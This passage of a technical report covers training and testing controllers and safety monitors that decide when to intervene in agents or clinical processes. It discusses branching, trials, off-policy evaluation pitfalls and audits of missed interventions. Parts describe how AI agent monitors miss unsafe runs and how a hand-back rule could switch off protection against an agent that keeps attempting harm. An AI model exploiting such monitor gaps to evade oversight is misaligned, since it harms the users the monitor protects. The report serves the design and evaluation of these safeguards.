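The guardian could hinder a controller whose dangerous cases are rare. In its theoretical form, it draws the smallest region that leaves out no more than a chosen fraction of the log. In the running example, 100 of the 100,000 logged points are severe. A guardian allowed to leave out 1% of the log, or 1,000 points, could exclude all 100 severe points along with 900 suspicious ones. The limit would then usefully discourage the controller from letting a process reach a severe point, but both actions there would count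 as outside the region, so the guardian would not help the controller choose whether to intervene. A developer can check for this by counting how many points of each kind fall inside the region.

Kim and Oh (2026) also try to reduce pessimism directly, in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns from several consecutive logged steps at a time, which moves the value estimates closer to those of the logging policy. (The λ in the title is unrelated to the penalty weight.) They report less over-pessimism than earlier conservative methods, better results on standard benchmarks, and a guarantee of performing at least as well as the logging policy. But if staff rarely intervened at suspicious points, a controller could meet that guarantee by intervening just as rarely.

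## Finding out what the untaken action would have done

Reducing a controller's pessimism can make it more willing to use a rare intervention, but adds no information about what that intervention does. If staff seldom intervened at suspicious points, someone has to find out what happens when a controller intervenes there.

The log alone can't show what the untaken action would have done. Suppose staff intervened on 190 of the 1,900 suspicious points, and harm followed in 4% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. If we assume nothing about how staff chose, all or none of the 190 cases might have ended in harm without the intervention. Likewise, all or none of the other 1,710 might have ended in harm with one. The average benefit of intervening could then be anything from −81 to +19 units. When each case ends either in harm or not, this range is always 100 units wide, however many records the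 log contains. The estimate of 6 units depends on the assumption that the cases where staff intervened were like the cases where they didn't. A developer who can't defend that assumption has to observe the missing outcomes or simulate them.

### Running every action from the same point

Branching means replaying a process to one point and running each possible action from there. Zhang and colleagues did this in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They recorded an agent's run, picked a decision point and replayed the run up to it, discarding any replay that differed from the original. They then tried all three actions at that point, which were letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert and quitting, and scored each result. The controller is trained on these scores, but its input includes only what came before the decision, and it runs no trial branches once deployed.

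Every branch has the same history, so no hidden difference between cases can distort the comparison. Branching can also be used to compare several kinds of intervention. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, lists nine possible responses to a request, including warning the user, narrowing the request to what policy permits, undoing earlier changes, asking for approval, and blocking.

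After the branch point, each branch has to run under the same rules as the deployed controller. In Zhang and colleagues' offline data, "continue" means that the agent finishes without any further chance of help, whereas the deployed controller decides again after every step. Even if help would work equally well one step later, these branches show a large benefit from intervening now. Labels based on them bias a controller towards intervening too early.

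Branches also have to run to their natural end. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents' Last Doubt* that one attempt failed because they stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark gave zero to any unfinished run, and only handing the task over ended a run at once, so the trained controller handed off at all 6,771 test decisions.

Running both actions took about twice as long as letting the agent continue (2.08 times on ALFWorld). Replaying to points deep in a run takes longer. Testing nearly 300 points across 50 tasks took between 4 and 17 hours.

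### When nobody can replay the process

No one can return a patient to an earlier hour and try the other drug, so the alternative is to run a small randomised trial before training. At decision points where the right action is uncertain, the trial randomly assigns half the cases to intervention and half to continuing without it, and normal practice resumes afterwards. The two groups are then similar, on average, in severity and everything else that staff notice, even if nobody recorded it.

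Such a trial needs about 630 suspicious points in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a benefit of 6 units exceeds a cost of 2. For severe points, about 33 in each group are enough. The larger trial leads to about 38 more harms than if staff had intervened every time, and about 38 fewer than if they had never intervened. In the smaller trial, the difference is about 10 either way.

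Withholding help in a trial is unethical where people already have good reason to think the help works, as they do at the severe points. It is also unethical where one mistake could kill someone or injure people who never agreed to take part. Developers can often avoid withholding help by randomising only the cases that staff would have left alone, adding interventions to some of them and keeping every intervention that staff would have made.

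In the example with unrecorded severity, staff left 855 mild and 95 serious cases alone, and the benefit of intervening estimated from the log was −1.2 units. But random extra interventions among those 950 cases would show a benefit of 3.6 units, enough to justify the cost of 2. This method measures under-intervention directly, but it can't show whether the interventions staff already make are necessary. It also carries risk, since a disruptive intervention can ruin a case that was going well.

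A simulator can supply outcomes that neither method can. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers an agent that turns a network operator's requests into commands. To test a different request, a developer can rerun the agent's language model with the same random draws, but a simulation has to supply the network's response. Building a simulator is expensive unless the process already runs in software. If developers fit the simulator to the log, it also reproduces the log's faults. Such a simulator can only provide a guess about an action that staff never took, and more runs don't improve that guess.

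### Why a failure score is not enough

Branched outcomes let a developer train the controller on what an intervention achieves instead of on the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two runs that both have a failure score of 0.82. A stronger model could still finish the task in one run, but nobody could in the other, so the best action there is to quit. A controller given only the score has to treat both runs the same way.

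Better calibration doesn't help. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the runs that score 0.8 go on to fail. Recalibration usually applies an increasing function $T$ to the score $g$, and for any cut-off $t$

$$T(g(h)) > T(t) \iff g(h) > t$$

where $h$ is the history so far. The same runs lie above the cut-off before and after, so every threshold rule that is available afterwards was available already. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006. Its regret, the average shortfall from the best branch, stayed at 0.318. Calibration still matters to a developer who calculates the threshold from costs, as in the formula λ/($eL$), because that formula needs a true probability.

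The controller should decide whether to intervene using the expected score of intervening minus that of continuing, which Zhang and colleagues call the advantage. The advantage already includes the penalty for intervening, so the controller should intervene whenever it is positive. Subtracting λ from it would count the penalty twice.

To isolate the effect of the training label, the researchers changed only what the model learned to predict and kept the input features, model type and method of choosing thresholds the same. They did this for 26 sets of ALFWorld runs, with a perfect planner as the expert, and again for eight sets with decision points spread through each task.

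| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points throughout the task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score from continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Advantage of intervening | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Whether intervening succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Score from intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Scores from both | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Replacing the failure label with the score from intervening cut regret in the main test from 0.513 to 0.094 (95% interval for the reduction 0.340 to 0.501). Poor thresholds explain part of the failure score's high regret, which fell to 0.275 when the researchers used the test outcomes to choose its thresholds and the order of actions. A single score trained on interventions had a lower regret of 0.229 without that unfair advantage.

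Predicting the score from intervening works better than predicting the advantage because the controller can also quit. The advantage is close to zero whether continuing and handing off would both fail or both succeed, so it doesn't show when quitting is best. A low score from intervening does show it, provided the expert can rescue every recoverable run. That condition no longer held when the researchers limited the expert to two steps. Regret was then 0.316 with that score, 0.232 with the failure label, and 0.106 when predicting the scores from both continuing and intervening. A developer should therefore predict the two outcomes separately, especially when the help is limited.

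### The online test

In the online test on 300 new tasks, the helper was GPT-5.4, which was imperfect. The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed off less often than the failure-triggered one (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The two quit about equally often (28% and 27%), so quitting more often does not explain the higher success rate, but the controller trained on outcomes may have chosen better which runs to abandon.

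After penalties, the better controller scored 0.020 per task and the other scored −0.146, a difference of 0.166 (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176). Quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010, only slightly worse than the better controller. The margin is small because a failure loses as many points as a success gains, and the original agent alone succeeded only 24% of the time.

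### Where the gain is small

On two reasoning benchmarks, the intervention was to have the same model rework its answer with a calculator or a search. Training on intervention outcomes lowered regret by 0.029 on GSM8K's mathematics problems (interval 0.006 to 0.053) and by 0.019 on HotPotQA (−0.020 to 0.061). To test whether the intervention was too weak to matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced its outcomes with those of a helper that is always right. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA.

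This does not show that the failure score lacked information. With a perfect helper, intervening scores 0.9 after the penalty. A wrong answer scores −0.5, so continuing has an expected score of $1 - 1.5p$, where $p$ is the chance of failure, and the controller should intervene whenever $p$ exceeds 1/15. A perfect failure score would be enough, because intervention prevents the same share of failures everywhere. The remaining gain comes from estimating $p$ and acting on it more accurately.

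Branching can also show that an intervention isn't worth having. In a pilot at eight points in ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to reflect or make a new plan. Doing so beat continuing at no more than one of the eight points, and every controller trained on the results quit instead of intervening.

### How many branches are enough

Developers do not have to run every action from every point. In another test, the controller could continue, ask the agent to replan, hand off or quit. Running both active interventions from all 240 training points would have taken 480 extra runs. The researchers started with a few of these, then repeatedly added the twelve whose predicted outcomes varied most across the trees in their random-forest model.

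| Extra branches | How chosen | Regret | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failure score only | 0.337 | 0% |
| 48 (10%) | By disagreement | 0.158 | 76% |
| 120 (25%) | At random | 0.151 | 79% |
| 120 (25%) | By disagreement | 0.121 | 92% |
| 480 (100%) | All | 0.101 | 100% |

The failure-score baseline had no option to replan, which was the best action at 11% of points, so the total gain in the table is somewhat inflated. This doesn't affect the comparison between random and targeted branches.

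### When to act, search or ask

Liu and colleagues applied branching to agents whose mistakes can be irreversible. They used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools and talks with a simulated user. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment, forced each permitted kind of action for one turn and let the agent finish by itself. The choices were to ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The 3,115 resulting outcomes each received a score

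$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$$

where $s$ is task success, $c$ is the cost of interactions such as questions and tool calls, and $r$ is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation. Separate weights let a developer charge little for a question and a lot for an irreversible error. But Liu and colleagues set both to 1, so an unauthorised change cost no more than a failed task. Such errors occurred in 3.4% to 4.8% of branches, depending on the forced action, so they moved the average score of an action by at most 0.014. Doubling η made no clear difference.

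The controller, SURE-Act, predicts all three parts of the score and picks the action with the best predicted score. The formula has no penalty for overriding the agent. When the controller stayed on throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071. Each training label covers one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so it does not measure the effect of a long series of overrides.

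The researchers' remedy is to hand control back for the rest of the task once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23%, and the score was then 0.034 higher than the agent's own. They also tried the agent on 89 new families of tasks:

| Agent and tasks | Average gain | 95% interval over task families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, development families | 0.034 | −0.019 to 0.080 |
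| Qwen3-8B, new families | 0.022 | −0.021 to 0.066 |
| Qwen3-4B, new families | 0.058 | −0.006 to 0.130 |
| Qwen3-14B, new families | 0.025 | Not reported |

All the reported intervals include zero. Irreversible errors became more common in every evaluation that reported them, so any gain is in completing tasks, not in safety. It is unclear how much the controller's learned choices contributed. Liu and colleagues tested those choices on stored branches from the new families and found them no better than always taking the single best action. In a test on the development families, the controller gained 0.028 and forcing one fixed action about as often gained 0.008, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

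The controller also asked the user at only 0.36% of decisions, although 45% of its shortfall from perfect choices came at points where asking was best. It was tested on 24 pairs of tasks in which a search could find a missing fact in one version, but only the user could supply it in the other. The controller preferred searching in both versions of every pair. It had training labels for asking, but it had not learned to recognise when only the user could help.

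The hand-back rule limits needless overrides, and it worked better with a lower limit. On the new families, the gain fell from 0.036 with a limit of two identical proposals to −0.007 with a limit of five. In a safety monitor, however, the rule could be dangerous. Three proposals in a row to block an action may mean that the agent keeps attempting something harmful, and the rule would then switch off the protection. Anthropic's coding monitor instead goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row.

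### Labels from annotators instead of outcomes

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtained labels for each step without running any alternative actions. A language model read complete records of agent runs and marked three steps in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the action that broke the policy, and the last action at which stopping would still prevent harm. The correct response is to continue before the first sign, ask from then until the violation, and stop from the violation to the third marked step. A second model checked the labels against the history visible at each step.

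During training, the monitor loses a point for intervening before the first sign or for continuing after it. Steps that need no intervention are far more common, so Gu and colleagues give the two groups equal total weight, which in effect changes the penalty for intervening. If one step in ten needs an intervention, a missed one counts nine times as much as a needless one. A monitor that can't tell certain steps apart would then stop when the chance of a violation exceeds about 10%, instead of 50%.

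The monitor also learns when not to intervene from two other sources. For 512 unsafe runs, a language model wrote a harmless version that is identical up to the violation and then differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. The monitor also writes rules that explain its own recurring false alarms. Training keeps a rule if it clears at least half of a sample of those alarms and none of up to five known violations. A rule that wrongly clears 10% of violations would still pass a random sample of five 59% of the time, though Gu and colleagues make the test harder by including the most similar violation.

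They tested the monitor on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3% | 64.1% |
| After imitating the labels | 35.4% | 81.8% |
| After adding step-by-step rewards | 27.2% | 79.1% |
| After adding feedback on reasoning (StepSafe-4B) | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
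| StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

Imitation taught the monitor to leave safe runs alone, but it then missed slightly more unsafe runs than before training, perhaps because 80% of the labels in the imitation data were "continue". The step-by-step rewards corrected the increase in misses. The feedback on reasoning, which includes the false-alarm rules, then helped the monitor separate similar cases. Given a safe and an unsafe run of the same task, it classified both correctly in 75.5% of pairs, up from 68.2%. However, the feedback also slightly increased missed or late interventions, from 20.2% to 21.3% in a separate timing test.

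StepSafe's labels take fewer resources to produce than branches, but they are opinions about what an intervention would have done. Gu and colleagues found that ranking monitors by these timing labels gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the benchmarks' own labels. This agreement supports the judgement of which runs were unsafe, but nobody ran the alternatives to check whether asking a question would have prevented the harm. The rewards also don't account for any damage that stopping does to the task.

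### Noisy branches, simulated users and harms that cannot be replayed

One run of each action may not reveal which is better on average. Zhang and colleagues repeated both actions five times at 72 points in ALFWorld and 72 in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The best action changed at 4% of the points in ALFWorld and 8% in ScienceWorld, mostly where the two actions were nearly equal. In Liu and colleagues' data, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points over three rounds of labelling, even though the model always chose its most likely output. A full handoff to an expert usually has a large effect, while a single forced turn has a small effect that the agent can later undo.

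Noise can teach a controller to intervene too rarely if the training method counts how often each action scores higher. At a suspicious point in the running example, intervening scores 4 units more than continuing on average, after subtracting the penalty of 2 for intervening. But if a developer runs each action once, intervening scores higher in only about 10% of pairs. In most of the others, no harm follows either action, so intervening only adds the penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that the ranking loss they use, on its own, favours the action that scores higher more often, even if the other is better on average. A controller trained with only that loss on these pairs would never intervene at the suspicious points.

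The developer would have to average about ten runs of each action at every point before most comparisons favoured intervening. Predicting the average score directly avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues combine a score-prediction loss with a ranking loss, and adding the ranking loss improved the choice of actions in their data.

Simulated users introduce errors that more runs won't remove. A language model playing the user may answer every question promptly and never get annoyed, which makes asking look better than it is. It may also fail to supply background knowledge a real user would have, which makes asking look worse. TrajSafe, the conversation monitor, learned from simulated users too. Before relying on simulated branches, a developer should compare a sample of the simulated replies with real people's replies.

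Some harms never show up in a branch. A developer can delete a copied database repeatedly, but an email to a real customer can't be recalled, so the copy has to intercept it and someone has to estimate what effect it would have had. Rare dangers are also easy to miss when choosing where to branch. A random sample of 1,000 decision points from the running example would contain one severe point on average, so developers need to seek such points out, using staff reports and past incidents as well as the controller's risk score.

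## Testing for missed interventions before and after release

Branching and trials supply outcomes that a log lacks, but usually for only a few hundred decision points. To judge a whole controller before release, developers mostly use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how the controller would have done on the cases in the log. Its most common form can rate a controller that never intervenes above careful staff, so whoever approves a controller needs other tests too. Testing also has to continue after release, because the log then starts to fill with the controller's own decisions.

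### Estimating a new policy from old records

Importance sampling reweights past cases so that, together, they resemble what the new policy would have produced. It takes four steps:

1. For each decision in the log, estimate the probability that staff would take the action they took, given what the log records.
2. Calculate the probability that the new controller would take the same action.
3. Divide the second probability by the first, and multiply these ratios over all the decisions in a case to get its weight.
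4. Average the outcomes using the weights.

In symbols, with $\pi_b$ for the logging policy, $\pi_e$ for the new one and $H_i$ for the harm in case $i$,

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i H_i, \qquad \hat H_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The ordinary estimate $\hat H$ is right on average if its assumptions hold, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. The weighted version reduces this variation but introduces a small bias.

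The log contains 1,900 suspicious cases, 950 mild and 950 serious, but nobody recorded which were which. Staff intervened in half of the 1,900. Evaluating "never intervene" means giving a weight of 2 to each of the 950 cases where they did not intervene, and a weight of zero to the rest.

| Policy | Estimated harm rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 5.2% | 10% |
| Staff | 5.8% | 5.8% |
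| Always intervene | 6.4% | 4% |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order. The effective sample size is 950 for both new policies, half the size of the log, so it does not reveal the error. It measures how noisy an estimate is, and this error comes from confounding.

### When no past case matches

Importance sampling also needs overlap: staff must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take in the same situation. Suppose severity is fully recorded, and staff intervened on a random half of the 1,900 suspicious points and on all 100 severe ones. If no one intervened on any of these 2,000 points, the true harm rate would be 11.5%. The weighted estimate is 10%, because staff left no severe point alone and the estimate therefore covers only the suspicious ones.

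The ordinary estimate depends on whether the log scores harms or survivals. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, give the general rule that the estimate leaves out whatever the unsupported actions would have earned. If the log scores harms, the severe points count as harmless and the estimated harm rate is 9.5%, whereas if it scores survivals, the same points count as deaths and the estimate implies a harm rate of 14.5%. A developer who codes outcomes as harms therefore gives inaction an advantage wherever staff always intervened.

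In this small example, the average weight is 0.95 when it should be 1, which reveals the problem. In long records, the weights vary too much for that check to work. Inspecting individual weights doesn't help either, because the log almost never contains a case that would expose the gap.

### The policy of giving no drugs

The clearest real example comes from sepsis research. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients to compare four policies for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours: the clinicians' policy, a learned policy, random treatment and never giving either. Under a weighted form of importance sampling, never giving either appeared to be the best policy.

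The reason is the same as in the worked examples. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, every patient whose treatment ever departed from it gets a weight of zero. This leaves only patients who received no drugs, and doctors don't treat those patients because they are less ill.

Long records make the loss of data severe. If staff took the recommended action 80% of the time at each decision, only 5.5% of 13-step stays would match throughout. In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients kept a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula used in this report would give 25 or fewer. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

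Two other methods were no safer when tested. One trains a model of how patients respond and uses it to estimate the policy's value. With survival worth +100 and death −100, the estimate for the learned policy was about 70. Given the discounting and the usual length of stay, a policy under which every patient survived would score only 50. A developer can catch errors like this by converting every estimate back into an outcome rate.

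The other method plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots had the same shape for random treatment and for no treatment, so this pattern isn't evidence for the learned policy. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so patients with a small gap tended to be less sick.

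Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, repeated the zero-drug comparison with a replica of the AI Clinician, built with its developers' code. Both the AI Clinician and the zero-drug policy scored higher than clinicians under importance sampling, and the zero-drug policy scored especially well. Nearly all the models they tried for the clinicians' behaviour gave similar results, so using a different one would not have fixed the problem.

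To find the source of the estimate, they trained a model that predicts a clinician's choice from the patient's similarity to ten real past patients, called prototypes. One prototype had received aggressive treatment, probably for severe sepsis. Clinicians rarely left similar patients untreated, so most of these patients did not count toward the zero-drug estimate. For two other prototypes, the AI Clinician recommended a combination of moderate fluid and low-dose vasopressor that clinicians never gave to similar patients, so the AI Clinician's estimated value does not reflect that choice.

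Matsson and Johansson also measured the error in a sepsis simulator, where they could run a policy and see its true value. Importance sampling was off by 0.40 on average when an ordinary neural network modelled the clinicians, and by 0.46 when a model with ten prototypes did, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. An error of 0.40 is about 20 percentage points of mortality, which is more than any plausible difference between two treatment policies.

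### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and three colleagues reported that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than clinicians, and argued that the bias behind that score could also be inflating the learned policy's score. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the zero-drug estimate is based only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that this bias explains their result, because the AI Clinician on average gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. If the method rewarded inaction, they argued, the learned policy would have recommended no drugs.

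That argument shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a zero-drug policy, but it doesn't show that the estimate of its value is accurate. Importance sampling drops every patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation, whatever the recommendation was, and the remaining patients can be unusual in other ways.

Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that the critics had used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs, so their results are weak evidence on whether the original can be reproduced. The objection is fair, but it does not invalidate the zero-drug result, which Matsson and Johansson later obtained with the developers' code.

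The developers' evidence on overlap is mixed. In 513 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 they had chosen it 5% of the time or less, so a single such state removes nearly all the patients who pass through it and whose treatment had matched the recommendations until then. When the developers simulated patients under the clinicians' policy, mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. The match is excellent, but it tests the model only on treatments that clinicians actually gave.

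The two sides were closer on the practical question than the tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept that is not ready for clinical use and needs prospective testing. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had also written the 2018 warnings with Gottesman.

### An effective sample size of one

Newer methods still have this problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose treatments as clinicians would. A separate model then picks the most promising of eight proposals. They tested the result on 500 patients using fitted Q-evaluation, which Rhee also used on the stroke registry, and a doubly robust estimate, which starts from the fitted model's predictions and corrects them with importance weights. Values run from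 −1 to +1, and the last column is calculated from the published weights.

| Policy | Doubly robust value | Fitted value | Effective sample size | Weight on one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Learned policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| Language model without training | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 | 63% |
| Pei and colleagues' policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 67% |
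| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 99% |

For the policy in the style of the AI Clinician, one of 500 patients receives almost all the weight. One estimator rates the policy far below clinicians, and the other rates it above them. The estimated value of random treatment is lower than the value would be if every patient had died.

Pei and colleagues' own policy scores higher than clinicians on both estimators, by 0.214 on the first (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). That interval is narrow for an effective sample size of 1.9, but it ignores any error in the fitted models. Both estimators use the same fitted predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Pei and colleagues state that these are retrospective estimates, not treatment effects. They compare their policy with random treatment but not with never treating, which would have been a useful check on the estimators.

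Matching the clinicians' decisions closely is difficult. Even a simple network trained only to imitate them had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences at each step multiply over a patient's stay.

### Test the estimator first

A developer should therefore run "never intervene" and "always intervene" through the same evaluation as the new controller. If never intervening scores better than the staff, either the staff's interventions do more harm than good or the estimate is wrong. Vasudev and colleagues found cases where intervening did harm, with agents that did better without a critic. Only evidence from outside the log, such as branches or a small trial, can separate the two explanations. Until someone has that evidence, the estimate shouldn't count in favour of any controller.

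The developer also needs to list the situations in which the controller would take an action that staff hardly ever took. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to current practice, and choosing among actions that clinicians took. This makes the estimate more reliable, but if staff hardly ever intervened, it also rules out the correction that a controller that intervenes too rarely most needs, which is intervening more often.

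Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. Tang and Wiens propose asking clinicians what would have happened under an action the patient did not receive, as a stage between testing on the log and testing on patients. Adding the answers to the log as extra rows distorts the estimate, because situations with answers then look more common than they are. In their small example, where every policy is worth 0.5, the extra rows produced an estimate of 2/3. Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each case's weight of 1 between the recorded outcome and the expert's answer.

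Suppose reviewers put the risk of continuing at 40% for the 100 severe points where staff always intervened. Including their answers would raise the weighted estimate for "never intervene" from 10% to the correct 11.5%. Those answers are still opinions, and Tang and Wiens tested the method on toy problems and a simulator.

### Report misses by severity

An average over all decision points can hide the failures that matter most. The miss rate is the share of cases needing intervention in which the controller neither intervened nor escalated. These four controllers run on the 100,000 points of the running example and never escalate:

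| Controller | Miss rate, all | Suspicious | Severe | Expected adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 184 |
| Misses 5% of each kind | 5% | 5% | 5% | 191 |
| Misses every severe point | 5% | 0% | 100% | 214 |
| Intervenes only on severe points | 95% | 100% | 0% | 298 |

Two of these controllers have the same overall miss rate, but one ignores every severe point. Comparing average outcomes might not reveal this. If each controller runs on its own 100,000 points, the difference between 184 and 214 adverse outcomes is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. Among the 100 severe points, the controllers have 10 and 40 adverse outcomes, a difference of more than five standard errors.

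Gottesman and colleagues found this failure in their own learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, might work better. A clinician comparing recommendations across levels of severity would notice this at once.

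The same breakdown can expose needless interventions. When the researchers let a controller decide only about intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

### Plant known dangers

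Severe cases are too rare for an ordinary test set to include enough of them, so the developer has to add known ones from past incidents, staff reports or branched runs. These cases should pass through the same software as real ones, with any harmful effects blocked.

If the controller catches all of $n$ independent planted cases, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$. Testers need 59 cases without a miss to claim a miss rate below 5%, and 299 to claim one below 1%. The limit applies only to dangers like the planted ones, so a controller that catches 59 versions of the same database deletion may still miss leaked passwords.

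Each planted danger also needs a matching harmless case that differs in one relevant detail, like the pairs Gu and colleagues made for their monitor. Otherwise, a controller could pass the tests by always intervening.

### Run silently beside staff

In a silent run, the controller receives live cases and records what it would do, while staff decide as usual without seeing its recommendations. This tests the controller on current cases and real data feeds, but it can't show what would have happened if staff had followed the recommendations.

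How to interpret a disagreement between staff and the controller depends on which of them chose to intervene. If staff intervened and the controller would have continued, a good outcome does not show that the controller was right, because the intervention may have caused it. Reviewers have to judge these cases by what was known at the time. If staff continued and the controller would have intervened, the log records the outcome of continuing, and frequent harm in these cases suggests that staff are missing something.

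During a silent run, testers should also ask staff to record why they held back, because the patient data may not show their reasons. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained agents that consistently recommended vasopressors for sepsis patients close to death. Clinicians gave the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that families often decide to stop intensive treatment and that the data did not include those decisions, so what looks like under-treatment may have been deliberate.

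The rarer severe points are, the longer the run must be. In the running example, one in a thousand decision points is severe, so a run needs about 59,000 decision points to include 59 severe ones.

### Set the limits before seeing the results

A developer who tests many controllers will eventually find one that passes by luck. If 20 controllers are no better than staff and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. As Matsson and Johansson describe it, the method for building the AI Clinician is to train 500 policies on different splits of the data and keep the one with the best test result. When the estimates are as noisy as these, the chosen policy's estimate is likely to be too high, so the policy needs another test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

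Pei and colleagues set limits in advance for a second hospital. At every time step, the effective sample size on the validation data had to be at least 10 patients and at least 10% of the total, and no patient could carry more than 10% of the weight. They mixed each policy with a model of the clinicians until the weights met these limits. Their policy's advantage over clinicians was smaller there, at 0.058, with an interval that includes zero (−0.043 to 0.172). The two hospitals differ in other ways, so the stricter limits may not be the cause. The result also applies only to the mixed policy, so a hospital that deployed the unmixed one would be using a policy that nobody had evaluated.

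For a safety monitor, the written limits should cover at least the miss rate for each level of severity, the intervention rate on matched harmless cases, and the effective sample size below which the estimate from logged data doesn't count. They should also state who decides what to do if the controller fails to meet one of them.

### Audit the cases nobody flagged

After release, staff see the cases in which the controller intervenes. The missed interventions are among the other cases, which nobody reviews unless someone arranges it.

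Suppose the controller leaves 98,000 points alone, and reviewers check a random 1,000 of them and find no missed harm. The $3/n$ rule still allows a rate of up to 0.3%, or 294 missed harms among the 98,000, which is nearly three times the 100 severe points in the whole log. If the controller had ignored all 100 severe points, an audit of this size would still have a 36% chance of finding none. Reviewers would need to check about 2,900 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

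The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only 70%, 294 becomes 420. Planting a few known misses in the audit sample measures what share of misses the reviewers catch.

Auditors can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on cases just below the controller's threshold. If all the missed severe points were in the riskiest tenth of the unflagged cases, 1,000 checks there would almost certainly find some. But the controller may also give a dangerous case a low risk score, so auditors still have to draw part of the sample at random from all cases. They also need to record each case's probability of being sampled, because they can't calculate the overall miss rate without it.

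### How retraining can remove the evidence

Once a controller is running, its successor learns from the log of its decisions. If the controller seldom intervenes, that log contains few interventions, so the successor learns even less about them.

When trained on the staff log with 19 interventions at the 1,900 suspicious points, a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts two standard errors from each value estimate learned to continue, although intervening is worth 4 units more. If that controller then handles another 1,900 suspicious points, the new log will contain no interventions.

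| Log used for training | Interventions | Score of intervening | Score of continuing | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 19 | −15.0 | −11.4 | Continue |
| First controller | 0 | −102 | −11.4 | Continue |
| First controller, 5% randomised | 95 | −10.0 | −11.4 | Intervene |

Because the log has no record of intervening at these points, the algorithm has to assign it the worst possible result, which is a harm plus the 2-unit penalty for intervening. Off-policy evaluation also fails, because any policy that would intervene here has no matching cases. "Never intervene" matches every case, so it gets the strongest statistical support even though it caused the gap in the log.

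Keeping the staff log preserves the 19 interventions but adds no new ones. It can make matters worse with an algorithm such as conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimate of an action's value more when the action makes up a smaller share of the records. Interventions fall from 1% of the records to 0.5%.

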